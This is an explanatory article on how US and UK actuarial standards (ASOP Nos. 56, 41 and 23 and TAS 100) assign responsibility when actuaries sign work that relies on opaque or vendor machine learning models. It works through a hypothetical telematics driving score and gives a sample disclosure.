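# Professional accountability when actuaries rely on opaque machine learning models

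## What does an actuary sign for, and what makes a model opaque?

Actuaries estimate what uncertain future events will cost, mostly for insurers and pension schemes. A car insurer must set a price for accidents that may happen over the coming year. A pension scheme must decide how much money to hold for members who may live another forty years. Other people act on the actuary's figures without redoing the calculations, and for the most important figures, the law or professional rules require a named actuary to vouch for them. Sign-off is a named person's statement that others may rely on an output for a stated purpose.

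For most of the profession's history, the actuary who signed a document could, at least in principle, follow the model from the data to the answer. This is harder with machine learning, in which a computer derives a model's rules from data instead of taking them from a programmer. It is also harder with ready-made models, because their sellers often keep the workings secret. The actuary still signs the document, and who is accountable for the figure when the model is wrong depends on professional standards, insurance law, and how much anyone can learn about the model from outside.

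### The work that carries a name

Rate filings are the most public kind of signed work. In most US states, a car insurer must file its prices with the state insurance department, along with the data and formulas that support them. The usual legal test is that rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Unfair discrimination means a difference in price that the law does not accept as justified by risk, and the definition varies by state. An actuary normally writes the supporting memorandum, and some states also require a signed certification. The department's reviewers rely on these documents, and policyholders rely on them without seeing them.

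An insurer sets aside reserves for past accidents it has not finished paying for, and a bad estimate can hide insolvency for years. Almost every US insurer of cars, homes and businesses therefore files a yearly reserve opinion, in which an actuary appointed by its board judges whether the reserves are reasonable. The actuary can also call them inadequate or excessive, or decline to give an opinion. Regulators, auditors and the board use the document.

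Pension valuations help determine how much an employer must pay into a scheme. For US private-sector plans that promise a set income, only an enrolled actuary, licensed by a federal board, may sign the funding schedule in the plan's annual report to the government. UK trustees appoint an individual, not a firm, as scheme actuary. Actuaries' advice to boards is less public. The financial regulator must approve the appointment of a UK insurer's chief actuary, who reports to the directors on reserves and underwriting policy (which risks the company accepts and on what terms).

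To sign these documents, US actuaries must pass the professional exams, gain supervised experience in the particular kind of work, and then keep up continuing education. The signatory vouches for the data, the method and the judgement behind an estimate, but does not promise that the estimate will prove correct. Reserves that turn out 10% short may have been a good estimate in a bad year. Actuaries can therefore sign for something uncertain, but it can also be hard to show afterwards that somebody signed badly.

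Actuaries routinely sign work that relies on another party's data, model or expertise, meaning that they use it without fully checking it. Property insurers, for example, have priced hurricane risk with vendors' models since the 1990s. The actuary's work also has intended users, the people whom the actuary identifies as able to rely on it.

Different bodies set the rules in the US and the UK. The Actuarial Standards Board issues the Actuarial Standards of Practice (ASOPs), which bind US actuaries. The American Academy of Actuaries, the national association for all the US specialties, sets the qualifications a signatory must hold. US state insurance regulators write model rules and bulletins through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), and these take effect only in states that adopt them. In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) issues the technical standards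 for actuarial work, including the general standard, TAS 100. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries examines, certifies and disciplines UK actuaries.

### From a rating table to a neural network

The generalised linear model (GLM) has been the standard pricing tool in car insurance for decades. In its usual form it starts from a base cost and multiplies it by one number for each fact about the customer. A toy version, with invented figures:

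| Rating factor | Category | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's age | 17–24 | 1.80 |
| | 25–64 | 1.00 |
| | 65 and over | 1.15 |
| Miles per year | under 7,500 | 0.90 |
| | 7,500–15,000 | 1.00 |
| | over 15,000 | 1.20 |
| At-fault claim in the past three years | no | 1.00 |
| | yes | 1.40 |

With a base of $600, a 22-year-old who drives 18,000 miles a year and has no claims has an expected cost of 600 × 1.80 × 1.20 × 1.00 = $1,296. Statistical software finds the multipliers by fitting an equation to past claims:

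log(expected cost) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x records a fact about the driver (for example, 1 if aged 17 to 24 and 0 if not), and each β is a coefficient. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product, so a coefficient of 0.588 becomes a multiplier of 1.80.

Anyone can see from the last row that a past claim adds 40%, whatever the driver's age or mileage. A regulator who thinks 40% is too steep can ask for the evidence behind that number. The actuary can cap it or drop it and know which customers' prices will change. But if young drivers with a past claim are riskier than 1.80 × 1.40 implies, the GLM will miss this unless someone adds a term for the combination.

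Gradient-boosted trees pick up such combinations without anyone specifying them. A decision tree sorts drivers by yes/no splits (under 25 or not, then over 12,000 miles or not) until each driver lands in a final group, called a leaf, with a number attached. A single small tree is as easy to read as the table above. Boosting starts with one small tree, fits a second tree to its errors, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The prediction is the scaled sum of the numbers from all the trees. A model with 1,000 trees, each with four levels of splits and so up to 16 leaves, holds up to 16,000 numbers, and every driver's price draws on 1,000 of them. Unlike the table, the model has no row for a past claim, which might add 25% to one driver's price and 60% to another's, depending on age, mileage and the other variables in the data.

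A neural network uses layers of arithmetic instead of splits. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple curve and feeds the output to the next layer. Even a small network, with 20 inputs and two inner layers of 50 units, has 3,651 adjustable numbers, and mileage affects the price through most of them. Raymond Sheh, a computer scientist, and Kevin Misener, a technology lawyer, discuss the consequence in the January 2026 bulletin of the research institute of the Society of Actuaries (SOA), a North American professional body. They write that one can trace a traditional model's odd result step by step, whereas explaining why a neural network denied a claim is far more difficult. Every multiplication in a network can be traced too, but the trace contains nothing that a customer or a judge would recognise as a reason.

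Practitioners disagree about where traditional methods end and machine learning begins. In *The use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in UK actuarial work*, a study by the UK Government Actuary's Department for the FRC, three survey responses treated GLMs as machine learning and six treated them as traditional (Davies, Kinshuck and Paterson, 2023). The label matters because some interviewees' firms ran a separate governance process for anything they classed as AI or machine learning, so the same model could get closer scrutiny in one firm than in another.

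### Complexity, secrecy and lack of expertise

A model is opaque when its user cannot follow how it works. The model may be complex, its owner may keep it secret, or the user may lack the training to understand it. The cause needs to be identified in each case, because a remedy for one does little to fix the others.

A model can be too complex to understand even for people with full access to it. An insurer's own data scientists can print out every leaf of a boosted-tree model and still be unable to state briefly why one customer pays more than another. A GLM with several hundred interacting terms can be just as hard to explain. The remedies are technical: a simpler model, limits on how many variables the trees may combine, or an explanation method, which estimates how inputs affect a model's output without examining its internal workings. Sometimes it is more sensible to abandon the model.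 One interviewee told Davies and colleagues about an attempt to use ChatGPT to read written reports on assets that a company might insure. The tool was highly accurate, but the company dropped the idea because it could find no pattern in the rare mistakes, some of which could have had catastrophic effects further down the pricing process.

A third-party model may be quite simple but still opaque to the buyer because its vendor keeps it secret. The vendor withholds the code, the training data or the list of variables because a competitor could copy them. The remedies lie in contracts and law: an audit clause, confidential disclosure to the regulator, or a refusal to buy. Dale Hall, writing in the July bulletin of the SOA Research Institute (2026), summarises a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on monitoring AI systems after release. One barrier listed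 in the report is that firms relying on outside providers may have no access to the data or model components they need to understand how a system performs.

An actuary may have to sign for a model that a data scientist finds routine but the actuary lacks the expertise to understand. The remedy is training, or a reviewer who does understand the model. Participants told Davies and colleagues that practitioners able to review machine learning work were in short supply, particularly in pensions and in finance and investment. One interviewee doubted that actuaries had kept up well enough to be credible reviewers. Some firms coped by converting model outputs into measures that their reviewers already knew. This helps reviewers spot strange results, but it is much less help in judging whether the model reached a normal-looking result for a bad reason.

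A single model can be opaque in all three ways, and removing one obstacle may only expose another. If a vendor hands over the code of a secret boosted-tree model, the model is no longer secret, but the buyer still has to make sense of 16,000 numbers.

### How widely actuaries use these models

The evidence suggests that actuaries use machine learning, other than generative AI, mainly in pricing general insurance (cars, homes, businesses and the like). It also suggests that most actuaries use generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text or code), but usually only a little and for office work.

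The UK study is the most detailed on the first habit, though it is now old. Davies and colleagues surveyed 104 people between January and April 2023 and interviewed 37 between March and June, with some overlap between the two groups. Respondents rated how far they or their teams used AI and machine learning, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extensively), and the average was 2.1. Pensions actuaries averaged 1.1, general insurance actuaries 2.5, and those in less traditional fields such as healthcare 2.7. Pricing in general insurance was the only area of work with an average above 2. The average for planned use over the next five years was 3.6. The researchers recruited mainly among actuaries who already used the techniques, partly through data science interest groups, so these low scores probably overstated use across the profession at the time.

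The main source on generative AI is a summer 2025 survey of Society of Actuaries members, reported in full in *SOA Member AI Survey* (Alaimo, 2025). Of the 518 respondents, 96 spent no time on AI. Most of the rest spent less than five hours a week on it, including 63% of actuaries with more than ten years' experience and 57% of those with ten years or less. The most common uses were brainstorming, drafting or interpreting documents, and chatbots. Around 80% or more of users in both experience groups reported saving time, while fewer than one in five reported better accuracy.

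Ingram's *AI Meets AW (Actuarial Wisdom)* summarizes the survey as showing that about 80% of actuaries use AI, compared with a Gallup figure of 45% for all employed people in late 2025. This slightly overstates actuaries' lead, because the Society's question covered time spent "learning about and/or using" AI or machine learning, so someone who only read articles about ChatGPT counted. More than half the respondents also had over 20 years' experience, so the survey is a poor guide to how junior staff use AI in the spreadsheets and code that senior actuaries sign for.

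More recent figures cover firms and mixed professions, not actuaries alone. Actuarial Post's *AI adoption doubles across the Lloyd's market in 12 months* covers a 2026 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, with 39 responses from firms holding over 60% of the capacity of Lloyd's, the London insurance market. About a quarter of respondents had reported using AI in 2025. A year later, use had spread across much of the market, but little of it was in core pricing, underwriting or claims decisions. About 72% had a formal AI framework and another 21% were developing one. Around one in four still handled outside AI suppliers under their general rules for third parties. In UK pensions, where actuaries had barely used machine learning in 2023, Actuarial Post's *AI usage is now universal across the pensions industry* (2026) reports that 100% of respondents use AI, up from 87% a year earlier. That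 survey, by the Society of Pension Professionals, includes many people who are not actuaries and counts any use of AI.

The Society of Actuaries (2026) and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, released the first report of a joint project on 1 December 2026. *Actuarial AI governance is lagging as adoption accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that this exploratory research found that governance frameworks built for deterministic models, which return the same output for the same input, are straining under generative AI. A reviewer can rerun a GLM and expect the same price to the cent, but a chatbot may change the wording or even the substance of its answer each time.

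These figures all count people or firms that use some AI, so they do not measure how often actuaries sign work that relies on a model they could not inspect. That could be common even where actuaries themselves use little AI, because the opaque model may be part of a product the insurer bought.

### A driving score from a vendor

In a hypothetical case, an actuary at a US car insurer wants to use a driving score in the company's rates. A technology vendor built the score from phone and in-car sensor data on braking, speed, time of day and distance, and sells it to several insurers. For each driver who agrees to share data, the insurer receives a number from 1 to 100. The actuary can see the scores, a general description of the input data, a summary of the vendor's own accuracy tests, and the insurer's claims records for drivers who already have a score. The vendor keeps the code and training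 data secret. About the model's design, it has disclosed only that it uses boosted trees, which the actuary has never built. The score enters the insurer's GLM as one more row in the rating table: drivers in the best band pay 0.85 times the base, and those in the worst band pay 1.30 times. The actuary can still read the table and defend the 1.30 from the insurer's own claims, but cannot explain why a particular driver landed in the worst band. The state requires the actuary to sign a certification, submitted with the filing, that the rates, including the part that comes from the score, are not excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory.

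## What must a US actuary do before relying on someone else's model?

Before signing off on a price that depends on a model nobody outside the vendor has seen, a US actuary is expected to find out roughly how the model works, test its output, and tell users of the work how much of it relies on the vendor. Most of these duties come from the Actuarial Standards Board's Actuarial Standard of Practice (ASOP) No. 56, *Modeling*, which covers work done on or after 1 October 2020. The rest come from ASOP No. 41 on communications, ASOP No. 23 on data, and the Code of Professional Conduct, which sets ethical rules for members of the US actuarial organisations.

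Few of these duties are absolute. ASOP No. 56 lists things an actuary "should" do, and the Actuarial Standards Board uses "should" to mean normal practice. Under the Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 41, Actuarial Communications* (2010), an actuary who departs materially from a standard can still comply with it by disclosing the departure, the reason for it and its effect.

### When ASOP No. 56 applies

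The Board defines a model as a simplified representation of relationships in the real world, with three parts that take in data and assumptions, process them, and turn the output into useful business information. The final text allows a model to use "non-quantitative" concepts, so a model need not be a set of equations. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Actuarial Professionalism Considerations for Generative AI* (2024) treats generative AI as a model like any other and applies ASOP No. 56 to it.

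ASOP No. 56 can apply to an actuary who buys a model as well as one who builds it. The Board gives the example of an actuary who uses a model that others developed and is responsible for its output. The guidance applies when the actuary judges that the intended user's reliance on the output has a material effect for that user. An error is material if it could influence a decision the user makes. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Modeling—for Pension Actuaries* (2023), a non-binding practice note, says there is "no bright line" for deciding which models are covered, but it lists machine learning and neural networks among those that may be. An actuary who decides that a model is too minor for the standard must still serve the client with skill and care under the Code.

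The driving score clearly matters because a driver in the worst band pays about 50% more than an otherwise identical driver in the best band. A reviewer in the state insurance department would therefore want to know if the bands were wrong.

The standard applies only to the work the actuary is responsible for, which may be a whole model or a small part of one. If it conflicts with another ASOP, the other ASOP governs, and the law overrides both.

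### Understanding a model and relying on one

Under section 3.2 of ASOP No. 56, an actuary who gives an opinion on a model or communicates its results should understand the model's "basic operations, important dependencies, and major sensitivities". A dependency might be an effect of mileage that varies with the driver's age. A sensitivity is how far the output moves when an input changes. The actuary should also understand the known weaknesses of the assumptions and methods, and any limits of data or time that could make the model unfit for its purpose.

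Section 3.4 covers an actuary who relies on someone else's model and has limited ability to get information about it or understand how it works. The actuary should disclose the extent of the reliance and make "a reasonable attempt to have a basic understanding of the model". That understanding includes, "as appropriate", the developer's original purpose for the model, its general operation, its major sensitivities and dependencies, and its key strengths and limitations. The actuary should also make practical efforts to comply with the rest of the standard.

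Sections 3.2 and 3.4 cover nearly the same topics but impose different duties. An actuary who does not know what drives the score has fallen short under 3.2, no matter how many times they asked the vendor. The same actuary may have done enough under 3.4 by asking, being refused, and reporting the refusal.

Sections 3.2 and 3.4 can be read strictly, so that both bind in full. On this reading, an actuary who has tried and failed to understand a vendor's model may experiment with it, but cannot publish its results without declaring a departure from 3.2. A more lenient reading treats 3.2 as one of the "other applicable sections" for which 3.4 calls only for practical efforts. The lenient reading fits the wording better. Nearly everyone who relies on a model also communicates its results, so on the strict reading 3.4 would hardly ever help anyone.

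An actuary's report should disclose a model's material limitations and *known* weaknesses, but an actuary who has seen little of the model will know of few. An actuary who spent a month in the code might list ten weaknesses, while one who never saw the code lists two for the same model. Readers can tell only from the statement of reliance that the second list may be shorter because the actuary knew less about the model.

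### From hurricane models to every model

Actuaries relied on other people's models long before machine learning. Severe hurricanes are rare, so an insurer's own claims are a poor guide to their cost, and actuaries use vendors' models that simulate storms and the damage they do. The Actuarial Standards Board began work on a modelling standard in the late 1990s because actuaries pricing hurricane and earthquake risk had to rely on models developed by other professionals. In June 2000 it approved ASOP No. 38, *Using Models Outside the Actuary's Area of Expertise*. The standard applied only to property and casualty insurance, the US term for general insurance, and for two decades it was the only ASOP specifically about modelling.

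In 2010 the Board asked its Life Committee for a broader standard, since the results of actuarial models had begun to appear in financial statements. It extended the project to every practice area in December 2012 and published four drafts before adopting the final text in December 2019. The treatment of other people's models changed along the way:

| Version | What an actuary with limited access to another party's model should do | Comment letters |
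|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | Make a reasonable attempt to understand the basic workings, sensitivities, strengths and limitations; "full application" of the standard "may not be necessary" | 48 |
| June 2016 | Make a reasonable attempt, which now includes the developer's original purpose; make practical efforts to comply with the rest of the standard | 28 |
| December 2018 | As in 2016, with the topics now qualified by "as appropriate"; also disclose the extent of the reliance | 26 |
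| December 2019 (final) | As in 2018 | |

(A draft of November 2014, which drew 37 letters, came between the first two.)

The actuary's duties mostly grew between 2013 and 2018. Under the Actuarial Standards Board's *Proposed Actuarial Standard of Practice* (2013), an actuary who could not see into a model could set aside parts of the standard and had to disclose only material departures. The Board removed this near-waiver in its *Modeling* (2016) draft and asked commenters whether the new wording on vendors' models was appropriate and clear. But the draft had a loophole, because actuaries were to treat the output of other people's models as data, so a vendor's score could have gone through the same checks as a column of postcodes. The Board's *Modeling* (2018) dropped that instruction, added a duty to disclose reliance, and introduced a section on experts.

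Part of the loophole remains because the final definition of data still includes output from other models. An actuary could argue that the driving score is just a data field in the insurer's own GLM. That argument is weak, since section 3.4 explicitly mentions vendors, and an actuary who chooses a score for its predictive power is clearly using it as a model.

Commenters seem to have worried at least as much about clarity as about strictness. The Board abandoned an exemption for "simple models" because its definition had not helped, and deleted a passage on safety margins because the guidance was not clear enough. In *Comments on Fourth Exposure Draft of the Modeling ASOP* (2019), the American Academy of Actuaries' Pension Committee praised the improved clarity but still had reservations. The final text also defines hold-out data, which a developer keeps back to test a model later, and includes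 it among the means of validation, a late change that matters a good deal for machine learning.

### Testing the output and asking experts

A vendor's secrecy is a weaker excuse for not testing a model than for not understanding it. Under Section 3.6 of ASOP No. 56, the actuary should evaluate model risk, meaning the harm that could follow if a model represents reality badly or people misuse it, and take reasonable steps to reduce it. How much effort is reasonable depends on the model's purpose and complexity, the controls around it, any recent changes, and whether the cost of a check is proportionate to the risk it removes.

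The Actuarial Standards Board separates testing the model from validating its output. Testing may include checking formulas and logic, reconciling inputs with their source, and comparing a run with earlier runs. An actuary who cannot see the code cannot check the formulas. Validation may include comparing output with past results, trying the model on hold-out data, varying key assumptions, and comparing the model with an alternative. Most of these checks require only the inputs and outputs, and some require only the outputs. An insurer with several years of driver scores and claims would have difficulty arguing that validation was impractical.

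The actuary chooses which of these techniques to use. The Board says the output should reasonably represent what is being modelled, but it sets no minimum for accuracy or amount of data.

Governance is harder to manage when someone else runs the model. An actuary may rely on other people's controls over a model, such as limits on who can change it. A nonbinding appendix lists further examples, including a process for managing changes and a check that a rerun gives the same answer, "if the model allows for such reproducibility". That qualification covers chatbots, whose varying answers strain existing governance, as Rosanes reported. A vendor's model might well give the same score on a rerun today and a different one after an update next month, so the actuary needs to know when the vendor changes the model.

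Section 3.5 allows the actuary to rely on experts in the fields behind the model and to disclose the extent of that reliance. In deciding how much weight to give them, the actuary may consider whether they are experts in the right field, whether others have reviewed the model and disagreed about it, whether the model has met any industry or regulatory standard, and whether the science is likely to produce useful models. The list does not include the expert's independence, and nothing in the section stops an actuary from relying on the vendor's data scientists, who know the score best but also have a reason to sell it. An insurer's own data scientist or an outside reviewer would be a better choice for judging the boosted trees, although neither could do much without access to the code.

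### Taking responsibility and disclaiming it

Disclosing reliance on a model is different from disclaiming responsibility for it, and ASOP No. 41 covers the disclaimer. An actuary who issues a communication is responsible for it except where the actuary disclaims responsibility by stating reliance on other sources. If the report does not name who was responsible for a material assumption or method, readers may assume that the actuary was. This default was controversial enough that, in an earlier draft of *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 41*, the Actuarial Standards Board's first question to commenters was whether actuaries should be responsible unless they disclosed otherwise.

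When another party has selected a material method, the Actuarial Standards Board distinguishes three situations:

- If the method does not conflict significantly with what the actuary would think reasonable, ASOP No. 41 calls for no disclosure. The actuary who stays silent takes responsibility.
- If it does conflict significantly, the actuary must say so.
- If the actuary could not judge it without substantial work beyond the assignment, or was not qualified to judge it, the actuary should say that.

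To disclaim responsibility in either of the last two situations, the actuary should state in the report which method was used, who set it, why that party set it instead of the actuary, and whether the actuary disagrees with the method or was unable to judge it. If an official form has no room for this, the actuary should put it in a separate document, such as a cover letter, and ask that the two be kept together.

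All of this applies only if another party selected the method. If the chief executive bought the driving score and ordered the pricing team to use it, the actuary can name the chief executive as the party who selected it. In the running case, however, the actuary wants to use the score. The actuary may be able to disclaim the vendor's choice of variables and boosted trees, but is responsible for the decision to use the score, the 0.85 and 1.30 in the rating table, the validation, and the conclusion that the rates are reasonable.

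A professional disclaimer in the supporting memorandum does not change what the state requires the actuary to certify. A careless disclaimer could also cause trouble within the profession, since a member of the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline, which investigates complaints against US actuaries, named responsibility and reliance as matters that could lead to discipline if handled improperly.

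### Data and competence

ASOP No. 23, *Data Quality*, has separate rules for relying on data from others. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' summary, the actuary should consider whether data are appropriate, sufficient and reasonable, try to establish what each item means, and look for questionable values and inconsistent relationships. The actuary may rely on such data but should disclose the source, any unresolved concerns, and whether anyone reviewed the data and, if not, why.

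The actuary in the running case can do all this for the insurer's claims records but has no access to the vendor's training data. The actuary can still ask what counts as "hard braking", or whether the phone can tell a driver from a passenger. If a passenger's phone records a bus journey as bad driving, the resulting score will look normal and the error will affect the price.

Precept 1 of the Code of Professional Conduct requires actuaries to act with integrity, competence, skill and care, and Precept 2 requires them to take on only work for which they are qualified. The Academy's committee warns that an actuary who is unqualified to do a job without AI is probably unqualified to do it with AI. This warning applies more strongly to an actuary who uses a chatbot to produce an unfamiliar kind of reserve estimate than to a pricing actuary who buys a score. The pricing actuary knows how to price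 car insurance and how to test whether a variable predicts claims, but lacks knowledge of boosted trees. A reasonable attempt under section 3.4 should probably include learning the basics, which takes days.

### The driving score under section 3.4

In the running case, the actuary should try to learn four things:

1. **The developer's original purpose.** The vendor may have designed the score to predict how often drivers claim, how much their claims cost, or how a fleet manager should coach them. The insurer's GLM predicts cost, so a score for coaching would need much more evidence behind it.
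2. **The general operation.** The vendor has already disclosed the type of model and the kinds of data that go into it. The actuary should also ask how many weeks of driving the vendor needs, how it converts the trees' output into the final number, and how often it updates the model.
3. **Major sensitivities and dependencies.** The actuary needs to know which habits move the score most and whether they interact, so that night driving, say, counts for more at high speed. It may also matter whether a phone and an in-car sensor would score the same trip alike. If the vendor will not answer, it may agree to score some invented trips.
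4. **Key strengths and limitations.** The vendor's accuracy summary may leave out drivers with low mileage, or states where the vendor has few customers. Every score also comes from a driver who agreed to share data, and such drivers may differ from the rest.

The actuary should also ask the vendor to confirm that it did not train its model on the claims used in the hold-out test. If the actuary holds back the 2025 claims when setting the table but the vendor has already trained its model on them, the test would prove very little, even if the score predicts those claims well.

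A disclosure might then read as follows, with invented results:

> The proposed rates use a driving score that the Vendor calculates from phone and in-car sensor data. The signing actuary selected the score but did not develop it. The Vendor does not release its code, training data or full list of variables. From the Vendor's documents, the actuary understands that the score comes from a boosted-tree model designed to predict how often a driver will claim. The actuary could not determine how much each input contributes to an individual score, and did not review the Vendor's data. The actuary tested the score on the Company's 2025 claims, which the Vendor has confirmed it did not use to develop the score. In each of five score bands, actual claim costs were within 6% of predicted costs. The test included few people who drive under 3,000 miles a year, and the score may be less reliable for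 them. The actuary takes responsibility for using the score, for the rating factors of 0.85 to 1.30 and for the resulting rates. The Vendor chose the variables and the modelling method. The actuary was not qualified to judge whether those choices were reasonable and does not take responsibility for them.

The first two paragraphs address ASOP No. 56, which also calls for a statement of the model's purpose. The last sentences follow ASOP No. 41. An actuary could leave the disclaimer out. A cautious actuary might prefer to learn enough about boosted trees to drop the words "not qualified", because a regulator who reads them beside a certification without reservations is likely to ask how the actuary could certify the rates.

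ASOP No. 56 does not require actuaries to disclose confidential information (section 4.3). If a vendor let the actuary read the code under a confidentiality agreement, the report could mention the review without listing the model's variables.

### Can disclosure replace understanding?

The main objection to section 3.4 is that the more a vendor withholds about its model, the less its customers' actuaries need to understand before they sign. What counts as a reasonable attempt depends on what the actuary can find out, and the vendor controls that. The state reviewer then receives a report with a well-drafted paragraph about reliance that doesn't help them judge whether the score is sound. The paragraph mostly helps the actuary, who can point to it if the score fails.

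The problem looks worse under ASOP No. 41, which calls for a report clear enough for another qualified actuary to appraise whether the work is reasonable. If the code is secret, a second actuary can appraise the hold-out test and the rating table, but has no more access to how the score was built than the first had.

The usual defence of a principles-based standard is that, unlike detailed rules, it survives changes in technology. The Board finished ASOP No. 56 before the first popular chatbots appeared, and the Academy could still apply it to them unchanged. A rule against signing for any model one cannot read would have kept simulated storms out of hurricane pricing and sent actuaries back to claims histories that are too short. Yukki Yeung, a former member of the Academy's professional responsibility committee, also told Hulme in *Professionalism in the Age of AI* that professionalism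 may come to look like a procedural requirement instead of a set of guiding principles, and a list of twelve mandatory tests would encourage that view.

The defence is convincing about flexibility but does not answer the complaint about secrecy. Hurricane models are only a partial precedent. Florida has a public commission that reviews them for rate filings, and its experts see far more than any one insurer's actuary does. A driving score may have no such reviewer.

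Section 3.4 of ASOP No. 56 works best where the actuary can validate a model's output against many claims, as in car insurance, and worst where results take decades to arrive or failures are rare. The standard would be better if it said that disclosure is not enough when the actuary can neither understand a model nor validate its output. An actuary can already reach that conclusion from the duty to confirm that a model reasonably meets its purpose, or from the Code's requirement of skill and care, but must do so alone and perhaps against the wishes of an employer who has already paid for the model.

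### No US standard on AI so far

The Actuarial Standards Board has no standard specifically on AI, and its published plans show no sign of one. The projects in its *ASB 2025 Annual Report* (2026) include revisions of ASOP No. 41, ASOP No. 12 on risk classification (the grouping of customers by risk) and the introductory ASOP No. 1. The drafts it announced during 2026 cover profit provisions, catastrophe losses, health risk adjustment, Medicaid rates and reinsurance pricing. The catastrophe draft has new guidance on adjusting the output of catastrophe models, the oldest kind of borrowed model, which the Board still treats separately.

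The Academy has filled some of the gap with non-binding advice. Its 2024 discussion paper on generative AI tells actuaries to validate results and rules out "Well, that's what the model told me!" as a defence. It also suggests they ask whether their reliance on the tool could withstand a professional, regulatory or audit challenge, and whether a check might miss the same errors as the tool, as when one chatbot validates another. Actuaries may also want to keep their prompts and the responses if answers may change from one day to the next. The paper focuses on tools that generate content. It describes predictive AI as working like traditional statistical models, which is little help to an actuary relying on a secret boosted-tree score.

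Darrell Knapp, a former chair of the Board, told Hulme that ASOP Nos. 56, 23, 12 and 41 make "a pretty good set of standards when you use AI". Others in the same article were less comfortable. Yeung pointed out that actuaries may be accountable for outputs they did not fully build or control. Tim Geddes, a member of the disciplinary board, expects trouble when data arrive in nearly final form, because an actuary cannot ask a tool whether the data are reasonable as easily as they could ask a colleague.

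Canada has gone further by opening a formal consultation on changing its actuarial standards to deal with AI. The consultation began with the Canadian Institute of Actuaries' *Review of the Standards of Practice* (2026), a notice of intent published on 26 May.

The revision of ASOP No. 41 may matter more than any new US document about AI, because any change to its rules on stating reliance and disclaiming responsibility would affect every actuary who signs work that relies on a vendor's model. The American Academy of Actuaries mentioned possible changes as early as January 2023, and a task force was still working on them in 2025.

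## What do UK standards require when a model cannot be understood?

The UK rule on understanding models looks stricter than the US one. Principle 5 of the Financial Reporting Council's *TAS 100* (2023) requires actuaries to understand the models they use, and makes no allowance for a reasonable attempt that fails. A US actuary who has tried and failed to understand a vendor's model can often still sign, as long as the report discloses the reliance. For a driving score whose method is secret, the effect of the UK rule depends on what counts as understanding and on whether an actuary who receives only the score has used the vendor's model.

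### Principle 5 and its five provisions

TAS 100 applies to technical actuarial work, which is work that centres on actuarial methods and requires judgement, or that a user could reasonably take for actuarial work because of how the actuary presents it. Members of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) must follow the standard when such work concerns UK operations, wherever they do it. A data scientist who is not a member need not follow it unless a regulator or contract requires it.

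Principle 5 requires models to be fit for purpose, with enough controls and testing for the intended user to rely on the results. Under its five provisions, the actuary must:

- understand the models, including their intended uses and limitations (P5.1);
- ensure that the models have an appropriate level of governance, which includes clear ownership, documentation, validation and control over changes (P5.2);
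- identify the extent of any material bias (P5.3);
- consider the implications of any material limitations (P5.4);
- consider the implications when a board, trustees, a regulator or another stakeholder wants the model to allow for material actions, such as discretionary pension increases (P5.5).

Bias here means a disproportionate weight for or against something. A model that underestimates every large claim is therefore biased, even if the error does not fall on any particular group of people.

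All five provisions are mandatory. TAS 100 also contains expectations, which use the word "should", and an actuary may depart from one by showing how the work still meets the mandatory requirements. UK actuaries have less room to depart from their standard than American actuaries do, because disclosure alone does not excuse a UK actuary from P5.1.

Material work must also carry a statement that it complies with TAS 100. The actuary must justify any material caveat in that statement to the intended user, and must be able to show evidence of compliance if the user asks. An actuary could in theory state compliance with everything except P5.1, but would then have to persuade the user that a model the actuary does not understand is still safe to rely on.

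### Who answers for a third-party model?

When the Financial Reporting Council consulted on this version of TAS 100, practitioners asked how Principle 5 applied to vendors' models, models from other departments and machine learning. The Council's fullest answer is its *Technical Actuarial Guidance* (2024) on models, revised in October 2024. It is not binding, but an actuary who ignored it would probably struggle to explain why after a complaint. The guidance applies Principle 5 to AI and machine learning models whenever an actuary uses them in technical actuarial work.

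An actuary who uses a third party's model to produce results for an intended user must comply with Principle 5 for that model. The third party may be an outside vendor or another department of the same company. If the developer also had to follow TAS 100, the actuary can judge how far to rely on the developer's compliance and any evidence of it. For governance, it may be enough that the actuary has seen the third party's arrangements and is satisfied with them.

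In one FRC example, a consultant builds an economic scenario generator for an insurer, which uses it to price a product with guarantees. The generator is a program that simulates variables such as interest rates and share prices. The consultant answers to the insurer for the generator and should be prepared to show evidence of compliance with TAS 100. The person who does the pricing answers to the insurer's pricing committee for the pricing and for the decision to use the generator. Both people owe duties under TAS 100. This would often not be true of a driving-score vendor's data scientists, who may not belong to the IFoA, in which case the insurer's actuary would have no TAS 100 compliance to rely on.

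Open-source code has no supplier to share responsibility for compliance, so that responsibility rests with the actuary who uses it. This is partly fair because anyone can read the code, but few pricing actuaries will read the library that fits their boosted trees. The FRC lets them keep their checks proportionate to the risk.

### When the actuary receives only the output

An actuary who uses only a model's output has different duties from one who uses the model directly. Suppose one actuary uses a model to estimate death rates for a pension scheme, and a colleague uses those rates in the scheme's funding valuation. The Financial Reporting Council calls the colleague's work "indirect use" of the model. Under Principle 4, the colleague must check that the death rates are appropriate as an assumption, but is not responsible for the model that produced them. If the output is used as data instead,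 Principle 3 requires the colleague to ensure that it is accurate, complete and appropriate.

A driving score also reaches the insurer as a number from someone else's model. If it counts as data, the actuary could check that every driver has a score, that the scores belong to the right drivers and that they predict claims, without having to understand the boosted trees that produce them. The US Actuarial Standards Board included a similar rule in its 2016 draft on modelling and dropped it two years later.

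There are good reasons not to read the UK guidance this way. The FRC's examples of indirect use, the death rates and an insurer's allocation of its own costs, do not involve an outside vendor. The supplier in the guidance is another practitioner, who is responsible for the model if building it was technical actuarial work. If TAS 100 does not cover a vendor's staff, then on this reading nobody would be responsible for the score under the standard. TAS 100 also defines data as facts or information "usually collected from records or from experience or from observation", which fits a count of hard-braking events much better than a vendor's prediction based on that count.

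The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) says that even when actuaries use a model indirectly, it may be important for them to understand its governance, material judgements and limitations, though they may decide that nothing more is necessary. Where actuarial work relies on information from outside the profession, the FRC's *Technical Actuarial Guidance* (2023) on the scope of TAS 100 suggests that the actuary say so and explain why the information is suitable.

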